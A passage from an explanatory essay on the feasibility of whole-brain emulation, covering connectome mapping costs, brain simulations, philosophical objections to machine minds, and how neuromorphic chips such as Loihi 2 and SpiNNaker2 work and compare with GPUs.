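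In *The digital sphinx*, Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe, Lawrence Hu and John Tuthill (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very realistically because the training had made up for a brain that had nothing to do with the body. A convincing walk is therefore poor evidence of emulation, and Shiu's neuron-by-neuron comparison with what happens in living flies is much better evidence.

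### From fly to mouse to human

The largest detailed map of a mammal's brain covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The MICrONS project published it in 2025, and Ding and colleagues used it to find which neurons tend to connect. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but it covers only 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. A sample of about the same size from a human is 0.00007 per cent of a human brain. Researchers have identified roughly 16,000 cells in it and fully proofread 104 neurons.

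This table scales up the fly's figures. The cost estimates use the $100 per neuron spent on recent maps of young zebrafish, and the proofreading estimates use the rate at which people worked on FlyWire.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Multiple of the fly | 1 | 500 | About 600,000 |
| Image data in terabytes | 80 | 1 million | 2 to 2.8 billion |
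| Cost of the map | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Proofreading in person-years | 33 | 16,500 | 20 million |

Mammals' neurons are larger and more complex than a fly's, so with the same methods the real figures would be higher. But the methods are improving. The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, 165 times the zebrafish figure.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for proofreading. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about $100 million and five years. The savings would come from expansion microscopy, from protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and from PATHFINDER, a Google program that helps check 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate,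 a mouse's brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take over seven million hours. Spending the entire $100 million on checking would allow less than $14 an hour, so the estimate depends on the barcodes removing much of the work. No one has yet used these methods together on a whole brain.

If they did succeed, each neuron would cost about $1.40, and a human brain would still cost around $120 billion. For a brain to cost $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

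Simulation has advanced further than mapping. In 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki in Tokyo ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), where Yamazaki works. Each neuron was divided into many compartments, much like those at the electrical level of the 2008 roadmap. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025) reports that one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

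Fugaku can perform more than 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second, according to Health Tech World's *Massive virtual brain allows researchers to study disease like never before*. That is forty times Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for a human brain, but Fugaku could not simulate part of a mouse's brain in real time. Modelling cells in detail takes far more computing than Kurzweil estimated for doing the brain's work in some other way. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, 1,600 times as many as the mouse model. If the running time grew in proportion, Fugaku would need about fourteen hours to simulate one second of activity in the human cortex, assuming the model fitted in its memory.

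The model was not a copy of any mouse either, since no synapse-level map of a whole mouse cortex exists. The team built it from data on cell types and the connections between regions. It represented a cortex at rest, not one that was seeing or learning. The team demonstrated that a computer can handle the calculation, but Arkhipov told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

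Even a perfect map of a mouse's brain would leave the fourth step undone. Scientists can record about a million neurons at once, which is only about 1 per cent of a mouse's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep recordings of larger brains incomplete for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers could measure nearly everything, and then applying those rules to mammals. Nobody knows how well the rules would carry over. The Asimov Press essay still describes a human emulation as likely within a few decades. That is possible, but very late for Kurzweil's dates. An emulation by 2029 is out of the question, and one by 2045 would need both a steep fall in the cost of mapping and a solution to the fourth step.

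### Scanning a living brain

All of these maps come from dead tissue. Kurzweil envisioned nanobots that would scan a living brain, so that people could merge with machines and not merely leave copies behind.

Scanning a living brain from outside would not capture enough detail to copy it. Water molecules move about in living tissue, which limits MRI scans to details of about 7.7 micrometres, over a thousand times too coarse for the 5 nanometres that the roadmap calls for. The brain also moves with every heartbeat, by 110 to 266 micrometres in cats.

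Kurzweil's plan gets around some of this. Almost every neuron in the brain is within a few hundredths of a millimetre of a capillary, so a nanobot there would be close to its target and move with it. But it would still have to make out synapses through the wall of the vessel and several layers of cells, and no known instrument can do this. It would also have to send out the data. Sandberg and Bostrom considered a proposed network of fibres inside the brain that could carry 10¹⁸ bits a second. It would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41 per cent of the brain's normal blood volume, and might obstruct blood flow if it ran through the vessels. They concluded that nobody knew enough about how such machines would affect living tissue to say whether the plan was feasible.

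The Stentrode, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes that sits in a large vein, is probably the closest thing to a nanobot that doctors have put inside a living person's brain vessels. It detects the combined activity of many neurons well enough for a paralysed patient to operate a computer. This makes it a useful brain–computer interface, but it has no bearing on whether a machine the size of a blood cell could map synapses. There is no good reason to expect Kurzweil's scanners by 2045, let alone by 2030.

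### Would brain-inspired AI come first?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that work on brain emulation might produce a different kind of machine first. An emulation needs good models of every important type of cell and circuit, but an AI engineer may need only a few of the brain's methods, such as how the cortex learns, and can use ordinary programming for the rest. Researchers will have some of these models before they have all of them, so engineers could build an AI from partial knowledge before the emulation was finished.

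The main argument that a brain could be copied without being understood comes from the economist Robin Hanson. When a company wants to run an old program on a new computer, it can write an emulator for the old machine without understanding the program. He thinks the brain is also a messy system that will be easier to move to a computer than to explain. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that someone could know all of a brain's parts and interactions without any insight into how they produce intelligence.

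Connectomes so far give Hanson's view some support. Engineers have had the worm's wiring for forty years and have not found a general method of learning in it. Lappalainen's fly model detects motion, which computers could already do. But Bostrom's argument is strongest at the fourth step of emulation. An emulated person could form new memories only if researchers set the rules for billions of changing synapses. To do that, they would have to know how synapses learn, which is the sort of knowledge an AI engineer could use.

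In either case, I. J. Good's loop could start without emulation. AI developers have made rapid progress with almost none of the data an emulation needs, so human-level AI is likely to come first by some other route.

### Objections of principle

Some critics think no program could copy a mind, however good the scan. Their objections concern whether an emulation could do what a person does and whether it would experience anything. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation able to hold down a person's job requires no strong assumption about the nature of mind, but one with experiences of its own requires the strong assumption that different physical materials can produce the same mental state.

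The physicist Roger Penrose denies that an emulation could have all of a person's abilities. He starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so human thought cannot consist of following such rules. He suggests that this ability comes from quantum processes in the brain that no computer could calculate.

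The usual answer is that the mathematician knows only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and nobody can verify that the rules their own brain follows are consistent. The physics is also doubtful. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states Penrose's theory requires would break down in less than a trillionth of a second, far too quickly to affect a neuron, though supporters dispute his assumptions. Emulation would offer a test, because if Penrose were right, even a very accurate model of a brain should fail at something the original could do.

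In a 1999 review of one of Kurzweil's books, the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer that wins at chess doesn't know it is playing chess. He had made the general case in 1980 with the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. His replies are perfect, but he understands none of them, and Searle holds that a computer is in the same position. He also compares simulated thought to simulated digestion, which digests no food.

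Kurzweil replied in 2005 that the man is only one part of the system, and that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle had already answered a similar point by supposing that the man memorises the whole book. The force of the comparison with digestion also depends on what is being simulated. Although a simulated stomach produces no nutrients, a simulated pocket calculator really does add. In any case, Searle allows the room to give perfect replies, so his argument places no limit on what a machine could do.

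Koch, the neuroscientist who attacked Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex, favours integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. In an ordinary computer, each transistor affects only a few others, whatever program is running. Koch therefore thinks that a perfect emulation of a brain on such a machine would talk and act like a person but feel nothing, just as a simulated black hole doesn't pull anyone in. A neuromorphic computer whose circuits were physically connected like a brain's might be conscious, so on his view brain-like hardware could matter a great deal for experience even if it added nothing to intelligence. Many neuroscientists reject the theory, partly because it implies that some simple grids of logic gates would be highly conscious.

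Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. The philosopher David Chalmers, who shares only part of that view, gave the best-known argument that a machine could have conscious experience. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their own experience. If the experience disappeared, it would either vanish suddenly when a single neuron was replaced or fade while the person went on sincerely describing bright colours and sharp pains. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that the experience would remain.

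His argument doesn't prove this, since Searle could accept that the person's words no longer match their experience. It also leaves open whether the result is still the same person, as Kurzweil needs it to be if people are to survive by uploading.

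## How do neuromorphic computers work, and how near are they to brain scale?

The largest neuromorphic computers can hold between one billion and ten billion artificial neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Seventy-five copies of Intel's largest machine would match the brain's count and draw about 195 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of what the Colossus AI cluster uses. But they would have at most a tenth of the brain's connections, and each artificial neuron is much simpler than a living one. The published brain models run on such machines are also far smaller than the machines' stated capacity.

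### Carver Mead's analog circuits

In Kurzweil's 2005 argument, neuromorphic hardware such as Carver Mead's analog circuits might make a $1,000 machine with a brain's computing power possible sooner, but none of the later steps depends on it.

Mead started neuromorphic computing in the late 1980s. Digital engineers use a transistor as a switch that is either on or off. Mead was interested in transistors kept just below the voltage that turns them on, where a tiny current still flows and grows exponentially as the voltage rises. The channels that let charged atoms through a nerve cell's membrane respond to voltage in much the same way. A few transistors can therefore physically reproduce behavior that a digital computer has to calculate. Kurzweil thought the digital calculation was several orders of magnitude less efficient.

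*Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* (2018), a review of the field, traces neuromorphic engineering to work Mead published in 1989. That year he also described a silicon retina, a chip that imitated the eye's early processing of images. In 1991, Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas built a silicon neuron. Logitech later used an artificial retina in a trackball to measure how far the ball had turned.

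Analog circuits take a long time to design, as Kurzweil mentioned, and unavoidable manufacturing differences between transistors also change their results. A digital circuit tolerates these differences because it still reads a slightly weak 1 as a 1. Nearly all the largest neuromorphic machines are digital, so they copy parts of the brain's organisation but don't benefit from the analog shortcut that interested Kurzweil.

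### Memory, events and addresses

In a conventional computer, moving numbers between memory and processor has become the main bottleneck. Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues point out in *SpiNNaker2* (2024) that peak arithmetic speed has grown about 60,000-fold every twenty years since the 1990s, while the rate at which main memory can supply data has grown only 100-fold and the rate at which chips can exchange it only 30-fold. This slows brain models more than most programs.

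Neuromorphic engineers split memory into many small blocks and put each one next to a small processor. SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester, has 152 processor cores, each with its own 128 kilobytes of memory. Each core runs one short program that simulates a group of neurons, and it can sleep when idle.

An event-driven machine does the work for a synapse only when a spike arrives. This often leaves it little to do, because most neurons are silent most of the time. If each neuron fires once a second and the machine works in steps of a millisecond, only about one synapse in a thousand receives a spike in any one step. A program that multiplies every input by every connection strength would do the other 999 multiplications needlessly. SpiNNaker2 is event-driven for synapses, but its cores still update the neurons at regular intervals.

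A chip has no room for a separate wire for every connection, so neurons have to share wires. This works because spikes are much alike, and the receiver needs only two pieces of information: which neuron fired and when. The sending core puts the neuron's address into a short message. A router looks up where messages from that neuron should go, and each receiving core looks up the strengths of that neuron's synapses and adds them to its own neurons' inputs. The message doesn't need to include the time, because it arrives almost at once. One wire can carry a great many of these messages in the time a biological spike lasts, which is about a millisecond.

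### One neuron, step by step

Most neuromorphic chips use some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) gives its equation for BrainScaleS-2, an analog chip developed in Heidelberg:

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − V_rest) + I

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes. C is the capacitance, which sets how much charge it takes to change the voltage. g is the leak conductance, which sets how easily charge escapes, and V_rest is the voltage the neuron returns to without input. I is the current from the synapses, positive if they excite the neuron and negative if they inhibit it. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and V jumps back to a reset value.

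For example, C might be 100 picofarads, g 10 nanosiemens, the resting and reset voltages −70 millivolts, and the threshold −50 millivolts. The leak then removes a tenth of the difference between V and its resting value each millisecond. An input current of one nanoamp lasting a millisecond adds 10 millivolts.

| Millisecond | Input adds | Leak removes | Voltage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | −70.0 |
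| 1 | 10 | 0 | −60.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | −61.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.9 | −51.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.8 | −43.7, so the neuron fires and returns to −70 |

Three inputs within four milliseconds make the neuron fire. If the same inputs arrived ten milliseconds apart, most of each would leak away before the next arrived. The voltage would never rise above about −55 millivolts, however long the inputs continued, so the neuron would not fire. Even this simple neuron therefore responds to the timing of its inputs as well as their total amount.

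A digital chip does this arithmetic at every step, but in an analog chip the voltage on a real capacitor rises and leaks away as the equation describes, so no calculation is needed. The components are so small that this happens much faster than in a living cell. The older BrainScaleS system, which fills an entire silicon wafer, runs 10,000 times faster than biology, according to *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026). At that speed it covers a year of neural activity in under an hour, which helps researchers study slow processes such as learning.

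### Learning from the timing of spikes

Many neuromorphic chips can change their own connection strengths by a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which neuroscientists first observed in living synapses. If a spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, it may have helped to cause the firing, and the synapse gets stronger. If it arrives just after, it cannot have helped, and the synapse gets weaker. In a common version, the change in strength Δw depends on Δt, the time from the incoming spike to the outgoing one:

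Δw = A × e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt is positive

Δw = −A × e^(−|Δt|/τ) if Δt is negative

A is the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. With A at 1 per cent and τ at 20 milliseconds, a spike that arrives 5 milliseconds before the neuron fires strengthens the synapse by 0.78 per cent, and one that arrives 40 milliseconds before strengthens it by 0.14 per cent. A spike that arrives 5 milliseconds after the neuron fires weakens the synapse by 0.78 per cent.

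The rule is local because it needs only two spike times, both available at the synapse. In BrainScaleS-2, each synapse circuit keeps an analog record of how closely incoming and outgoing spikes coincide, as *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019) describes. A small processor on the same chip can read these records and adjust the synapses' strengths.

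But a synapse that adjusts only according to timing has no information about whether the neuron is doing anything useful. Programmers train ordinary artificial neural networks by comparing the output with the right answer, then working backwards through every layer to find how each connection contributed to the error. That takes a lot of memory and communication. A method called e-prop is a compromise between the two. Gonzalez and colleagues describe a version on SpiNNaker2 that learned to recognise spoken commands. Each core kept track of its own synapses' contributions, and the chip sent the error to all the cores only at the end. This took 682 kilobytes of memory, compared with 859 for the standard method.

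### The largest machines

The figures in this table are capacities, meaning the most neurons and synapses a system could hold in its builders' estimation.

| System | Year announced or described | Design | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS wafer | 2010 | Analog, digital messages | 200,000 | 44 million | Up to 2 kW |
| TrueNorth chip | 2014 | Digital | 1 million | 256 million | 0.07 W |
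| SpiNNaker | 2018 | Digital | About 1 billion | Up to 1 trillion | Roughly 32–44 kW |
| Loihi 2 chip | 2021 | Digital | 1 million | About 110 million | Up to 2.3 W |
| BrainScaleS-2 chip | 2022 | Analog, digital messages | 512 | 131,072 | – |
| Hala Point | 2024 | Digital | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2.6 kW |
| SpiNNaker2 machine | 2025 | Digital | 5–10 billion | Perhaps 10 trillion | Roughly 14 kW |
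| Darwin Monkey | 2025 | Digital | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2 kW |
| DarwinWafer | 2025 | Digital | 150 million | 6.4 billion | 100 W |

IBM's TrueNorth chip has 4,096 cores, and *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) gives the chip's neuron and synapse counts. The power figure covers only the chip and comes from *IBM creates 'super' chip for Neural Networks*, a trade report on the trading website MQL5 about IBM's paper in *Science*.

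SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, has just over a million ARM cores, the kind of low-power processor found in mobile phones. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) points out that each core is a conventional computer with the usual memory arrangements. The machine is brain-like mainly in how its cores exchange spikes. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024) gives its capacity as a billion neurons and 1,000 billion synapses, depending on the neuron model. The synapse figure looks too high, because according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), each of the machine's 1,200 boards can simulate tens of millions of synapses, which would total tens of billions. The table's power total is calculated from the same paper's figure of 27 to 37 watts per board.

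The Dresden machine shows how much these counts depend on assumptions. It went into operation in April 2025 with 35,000 chips and over five million cores, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* explains that the figure of five billion neurons assumes 1,000 neurons per core. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, uses the same rule to count 175 million neurons on the roughly 175,000 cores of its smaller SpiNNaker2 system. But a year before the launch, TU Dresden (2024) had listed ten billion neurons for five million cores, along with "10 bill. synapses", or one per neuron. The synapse figure is probably a translation error, because the German *Billion* means a trillion, and the machine's 43 terabytes of storage could hold ten trillion synapses at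 about four bytes each.

Its power in the table is a rough estimate that assumes each of the 35,000 chips draws 390 milliwatts. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) uses that figure for SpiNNaker2, taken from a language-modelling benchmark. Cooling and other equipment would add to the total.

Hala Point, at Sandia, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. Intel (2024) reports that it can run its full 1.15 billion neurons twenty times faster than a human brain. Intel's previous system, Pohoiki Springs, had room for 100 million neurons and used just under 500 watts (Intel, 2020). The number of neurons per watt roughly doubled in four years.

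Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong, has about 2 billion artificial neurons on 960 Darwin3 chips. Zhejiang University, which built it, compares its neuron count to that of a macaque's brain, but the comparison holds only for the cortex, which has under two billion neurons. The whole brain has more than six billion. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports over 100 billion synapses, or about fifty per neuron, while a human neuron has roughly 1,000 to 10,000.

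*Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) describes another approach, a Peking University chip that stores data and computes in a single memory array. This takes the idea of putting memory beside processing to its limit. The chip's makers say it can model complex brain structures in real time. The speed comparison is with Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, and speed on one chip does not bring computers closer to holding a model of a whole brain.

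### What researchers have run on them

The brain models researchers have run are much smaller than these capacities allow. In the clearest example, a team put the fruit fly's connectome, with roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on 12 Loihi 2 chips, according to *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026). Twelve chips have nominal room for 12 million neurons, so the fly's neurons took up about 1 per cent of it. A real nervous system is hard to fit because its wiring is very uneven. Some neurons have thousands of connections, all of which must fit in the small memory of a particular core.

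In *DarwinWafer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe what they call a mouse brain, the largest mammal model in the builders' papers. It has 9.5 million neurons and 500 million synapses, and it ran on 32 chips that could hold about eight times as many neurons. The mouse cortex that Arkhipov and Yamazaki's team ran on the Fugaku supercomputer had a similar number of neurons, but they were far more detailed and had over fifty times as many synapses.

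Zhu and colleagues also measured how well the model's wiring matched the original data once it was on the chips. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order of connections from strongest to weakest is the same in both. It was 0.896 for a zebrafish brain of 70,000 neurons and 0.645 for the mouse. Nobody compared the model's activity or behaviour with a mouse's.

Networks can lose connections when they are moved onto neuromorphic hardware. On the BrainScaleS wafer, messages travel along a fixed grid of wires. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* develops a way to predict how many synapses a dense network will lose when the grid can't carry all of its connections.

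The analog experiments are smaller still. The prototype chip in *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* had 32 neurons. Engineers usually compare machines by running a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. They compete to run it faster than real time with the least energy.

### Scaling up to a human brain

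The simplest way to judge how far there is to go is to multiply Hala Point until it has as many neurons as a person:

86 billion ÷ 1.15 billion ≈ 75 machines

75 × 2.6 kW = 195 kW

The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024) made the same calculation for a round 100 billion neurons and got 226.2 kilowatts.

The brain runs on about 20 watts. The 75 machines would use almost 10,000 times as much, partly because they would run twenty times faster than the brain. If slowing them to the brain's pace cut their power use in proportion, they would need about 10 kilowatts, still around 500 times what the brain uses. The actual reduction would be smaller, because chips use some power even when idle.

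Counting synapses gives a much larger machine. The estimates that Carlsmith used put the brain's synapses at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵:

10¹⁴ ÷ 128 billion ≈ 780 machines, or 2 megawatts

10¹⁵ ÷ 128 billion ≈ 7,800 machines, or 20 megawatts

Matching the brain's synapse count with Hala Points would take 100,000 to a million times the brain's power. Doing it with Darwin Monkeys would take about the same power and 1,000 to 10,000 machines. Synapses are a fairer measure than neurons because a brain's abilities depend heavily on its connections. Seventy-five Hala Points would have about as many neurons as the brain, but only about 110 synapses for each neuron.

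A single Hala Point may already be fast enough to match the human brain, but it doesn't have enough memory to store the brain's connections. Intel says the machine can process 380 trillion synapses a second, and Carlsmith estimates that the brain's synapses receive between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion spikes a second. A conventional computer could store the connections in cheap memory outside the processor and fetch them as needed. Neuromorphic engineers designed their machines to avoid that fetching by keeping every synapse next to a processor, so a bigger brain needs more chips.

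Neuromorphic chips compare better with the brain on energy per spike than on total power. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the number of spikes its synapses receive each second gives between 0.02 and 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per spike, including the energy that keeps the cells alive. Zhu and colleagues report 4.9 picojoules for DarwinWafer, between two and 250 times as much. Their figure is approximate, because it comes from artificial benchmarks and the wafer's peak speed and 100-watt power would imply only 1.6 picojoules. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports about 13,000 picojoules per spike delivered on the square-millimetre model of cortex, using an AI accelerator from the British company Graphcore that is not neuromorphic but keeps its memory on the chip. That figure covers the work of a complete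 simulation, so the gap between the Graphcore chip and DarwinWafer is probably smaller than it looks.

Multiplying one machine to reach brain scale also ignores the links between the copies. Hala Point's cores can exchange 3.5 petabytes a second in total, but only 5 terabytes a second, one 700th as much, can pass between its chips. Zhu and colleagues consider slow links between chips the main obstacle to larger systems. They argue that these links waste much of the energy a neuromorphic chip saves, and that delays can disrupt learning rules that depend on the timing of spikes. To reduce the problem, they built DarwinWafer, which has 64 chips mounted on one piece of silicon. At the higher synapse estimate, matching a human brain would still take over 150,000 such wafers, connected by ordinary cables.

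Even so, 20 megawatts is clearly feasible, since Colossus drew about 300 in March 2025. Cost would not rule out a machine with a human number of neurons either. TU Dresden puts the cost of its five-billion-neuron system at €9 million, so about seventeen copies would cost about €155 million. Nobody has a good reason to build them yet, because there is no human wiring diagram or human-level program to run on them.

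Neuromorphic hardware is more expensive than Kurzweil had hoped. At Dresden's price, €1,000 buys hardware for about 560,000 neurons, a little over half as many as a honeybee has. Neuromorphic hardware has not made the $1,000 brain arrive sooner, and the delay he expected from analog design is only part of the reason. Engineers also build these machines in small numbers as research prototypes, so they lack the mass production that makes ordinary chips cheap.

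### What a silicon neuron leaves out

All of these comparisons treat an artificial neuron as equal to a real one. The equation for the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes about five arithmetic operations per millisecond. Spieler and colleagues' network, the smallest that has matched a detailed model of a cortical neuron, takes roughly 20,000. Much of the difference comes from the dendrites, which the simple equation leaves out. The equation also omits the chemical signals that spread between cells and the growth of new connections.

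Engineers can add some of this, but each addition uses up hardware. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* describes an analog array whose circuits can act as either 4,080 simple neurons or 2,040 neurons with a threshold that adapts to recent activity. The adaptive neurons can imitate nine typical firing patterns. *An Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Hardware System Emulating NMDA- and Calcium-Based Non-Linear Dendrites* (2017) adds active dendrites to BrainScaleS-2 by joining several neuron circuits into one larger neuron. Realistic numbers of connections also use up hardware. The BrainScaleS wafer can give a neuron more than 10,000 synapses by combining circuits, but its 44 million synapses would then be enough for only about 4,400 neurons instead of 200,000.

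A simple neuron may still be good enough for some purposes. Shiu's fly model, which used this equation for every cell, predicted feeding and grooming reflexes well. Nobody knows whether that would hold for a human cortex. If it did, scaling up by synapse count would give a fair estimate of the hardware a brain needs. If each neuron had to be as detailed as the one Spieler's team matched, the same chips could run far fewer of them.

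Using living neurons does not make a computer a brain either. *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (IO+, 2026) reports that a computer rack containing 16 million living human neurons went on show in Singapore in August 2026. The cells have all the chemistry that silicon lacks, but they grew in a laboratory, without the organisation that a brain gets from development and experience.

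## Can neuromorphic computers compete with the hardware that runs today's AI?

Neuromorphic computers can use much less energy than ordinary chips on small tasks with long quiet periods, such as listening for a spoken command. They have not beaten graphics processors (GPUs) at running a good language model for many users at once, which is how companies mostly run these models. In the best published test of a language model on a neuromorphic chip, the model was small, served one user at a time and scored only a little better than guessing. Larger "spiking" language models exist, but researchers trained and ran them on GPUs.

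Software is part of the difficulty. A machine with a billion artificial neurons is useful only if someone can train a network to run on it, and spiking networks are harder to train than ordinary ones.

### Why a spike is hard to learn from

Programmers train an ordinary network by calculating a gradient, which tells them how much the error would change if they changed each connection strength slightly. They then adjust every strength in the direction that reduces the error. For a connection of strength w into a spiking neuron, the gradient is a product of three terms:

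dE/dw = dE/dS × dS/dV × dV/dw

E is the error, V is the neuron's voltage, and S is its output, which is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. A slightly higher voltage doesn't change the output unless it crosses the threshold, so the middle term, dS/dV, is zero everywhere else, which makes the whole product zero. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) points out that dS/dV is infinite exactly at the threshold, which isn't useful either.

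The usual remedy is the surrogate gradient, which Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, explained for engineers. The network still sends ordinary spikes, but the training program replaces dS/dV with a smooth curve that peaks at the threshold θ. One common choice is

1 / (1 + 10 × |V − θ|)²

If θ is 1, a neuron at 0.9 gets a value of 0.25, and one at 0.5 gets about 0.03. Neurons that nearly fired therefore change much more than those that were far from firing.

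This works well in practice, although the theory behind it is incomplete. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) found that a surrogate gradient is generally not the true gradient of any substitute error function, so following it may not steadily reduce the network's error. The method can't adjust a connection that carries no spikes. It also uses a lot of memory, because the program has to store every neuron's state at each time step. A network that runs for 100 steps needs roughly 100 times as much memory for these states as an ordinary network of the same size.

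Conversion avoids the problem by training an ordinary network first, then replacing each unit's output with a number of spikes. An output of 0.6 becomes six spikes in ten steps. With only four steps, the neuron has to round it to two or three spikes. A neuron that runs for T steps can represent T + 1 values, so matching an 8-bit number takes 255 steps.

Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, measured how this affects accuracy. They converted VGG16, an image-recognition network, and tested it on small photographs from ten categories. It got 82.1 per cent right with three steps, 90.7 per cent with four and 93.1 per cent with seven. Ordinary networks with equally coarse numbers scored almost the same, so the errors came from the rounding rather than the spikes.

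### Early results on Loihi

In 2021, Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel surveyed results from the first Loihi chip. Conventional deep networks gained little or nothing from the chip. Networks that relied on feedback, precise spike timing or very sparse activity did far better, and some used orders of magnitude less time and energy than conventional methods.

Detecting a spoken phrase was one of the clearest successes for neuromorphic chips. In 2018 Peter Blouw and colleagues ran a small network for this task on several chips, one input at a time, with about equal accuracy. Loihi used about 0.27 millijoules per decision. The GPU used about 30, over a hundred times as much, though it was more than twice as fast. Movidius, a small chip designed to run neural networks on little power, is the kind of chip an engineer would actually consider for this job. It used about 1.5 millijoules, between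 five and six times as much as Loihi.

This task suits event-driven hardware because a device that listens all day for one phrase has almost nothing to process. A language model in a data centre, by contrast, does a great deal of arithmetic for every word and has a queue of users to serve.

### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, to Intel's newer chip, choosing a design that suits it. Nearly all the connection strengths are −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, so the chip can add, subtract or skip an input instead of multiplying. The model also keeps a running summary of the text. A transformer, the usual design for language models, looks back at all the earlier words, which takes longer as the text grows.

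The team put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip. The table compares the result with two Nvidia products, the H100 data-centre chip and the Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and cameras. All figures are for one user and a text of 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model and hardware | Average test score | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: millijoules per token | Reading: tokens per second | Reading: millijoules per token |
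|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370M without multiplication, Loihi 2 | 40% | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| The same model, H100 | 40% | 13.5 | 9,800 | 84,600 | 0.9 |
| 370M transformer, H100 | 41% | 20.9 | 8,200 | 60,500 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 500M transformer, Jetson | 51% | 12.6 | 1,200 | 3,617 | 5.3 |

Loihi 2 is three times as fast as the H100 when the model is generating text, and it uses a twenty-fourth of the energy. But the H100 is almost thirteen times as fast at processing a long text and uses about a quarter of the energy Loihi 2 does.

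Loihi's advantage is real but limited. The scores are averages over six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33 per cent, and Qwen, which has about a third more parameters than the model on Loihi, scored much higher. The models on the Jetson used 16-bit numbers, although numbers with fewer bits would have saved energy there too. Abreu and colleagues also left out the first and last layers, which convert between words and the model's internal numbers.

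Energy estimates based on a single chip can be far too low. From single-chip tests, the researchers calculated that the full model would use 59 millijoules for each token it generated, but it used 405 millijoules when they ran it on 24 chips. Some of the difference comes from communication between chips, which a single-chip test leaves out.

### Spiking models that run on graphics processors

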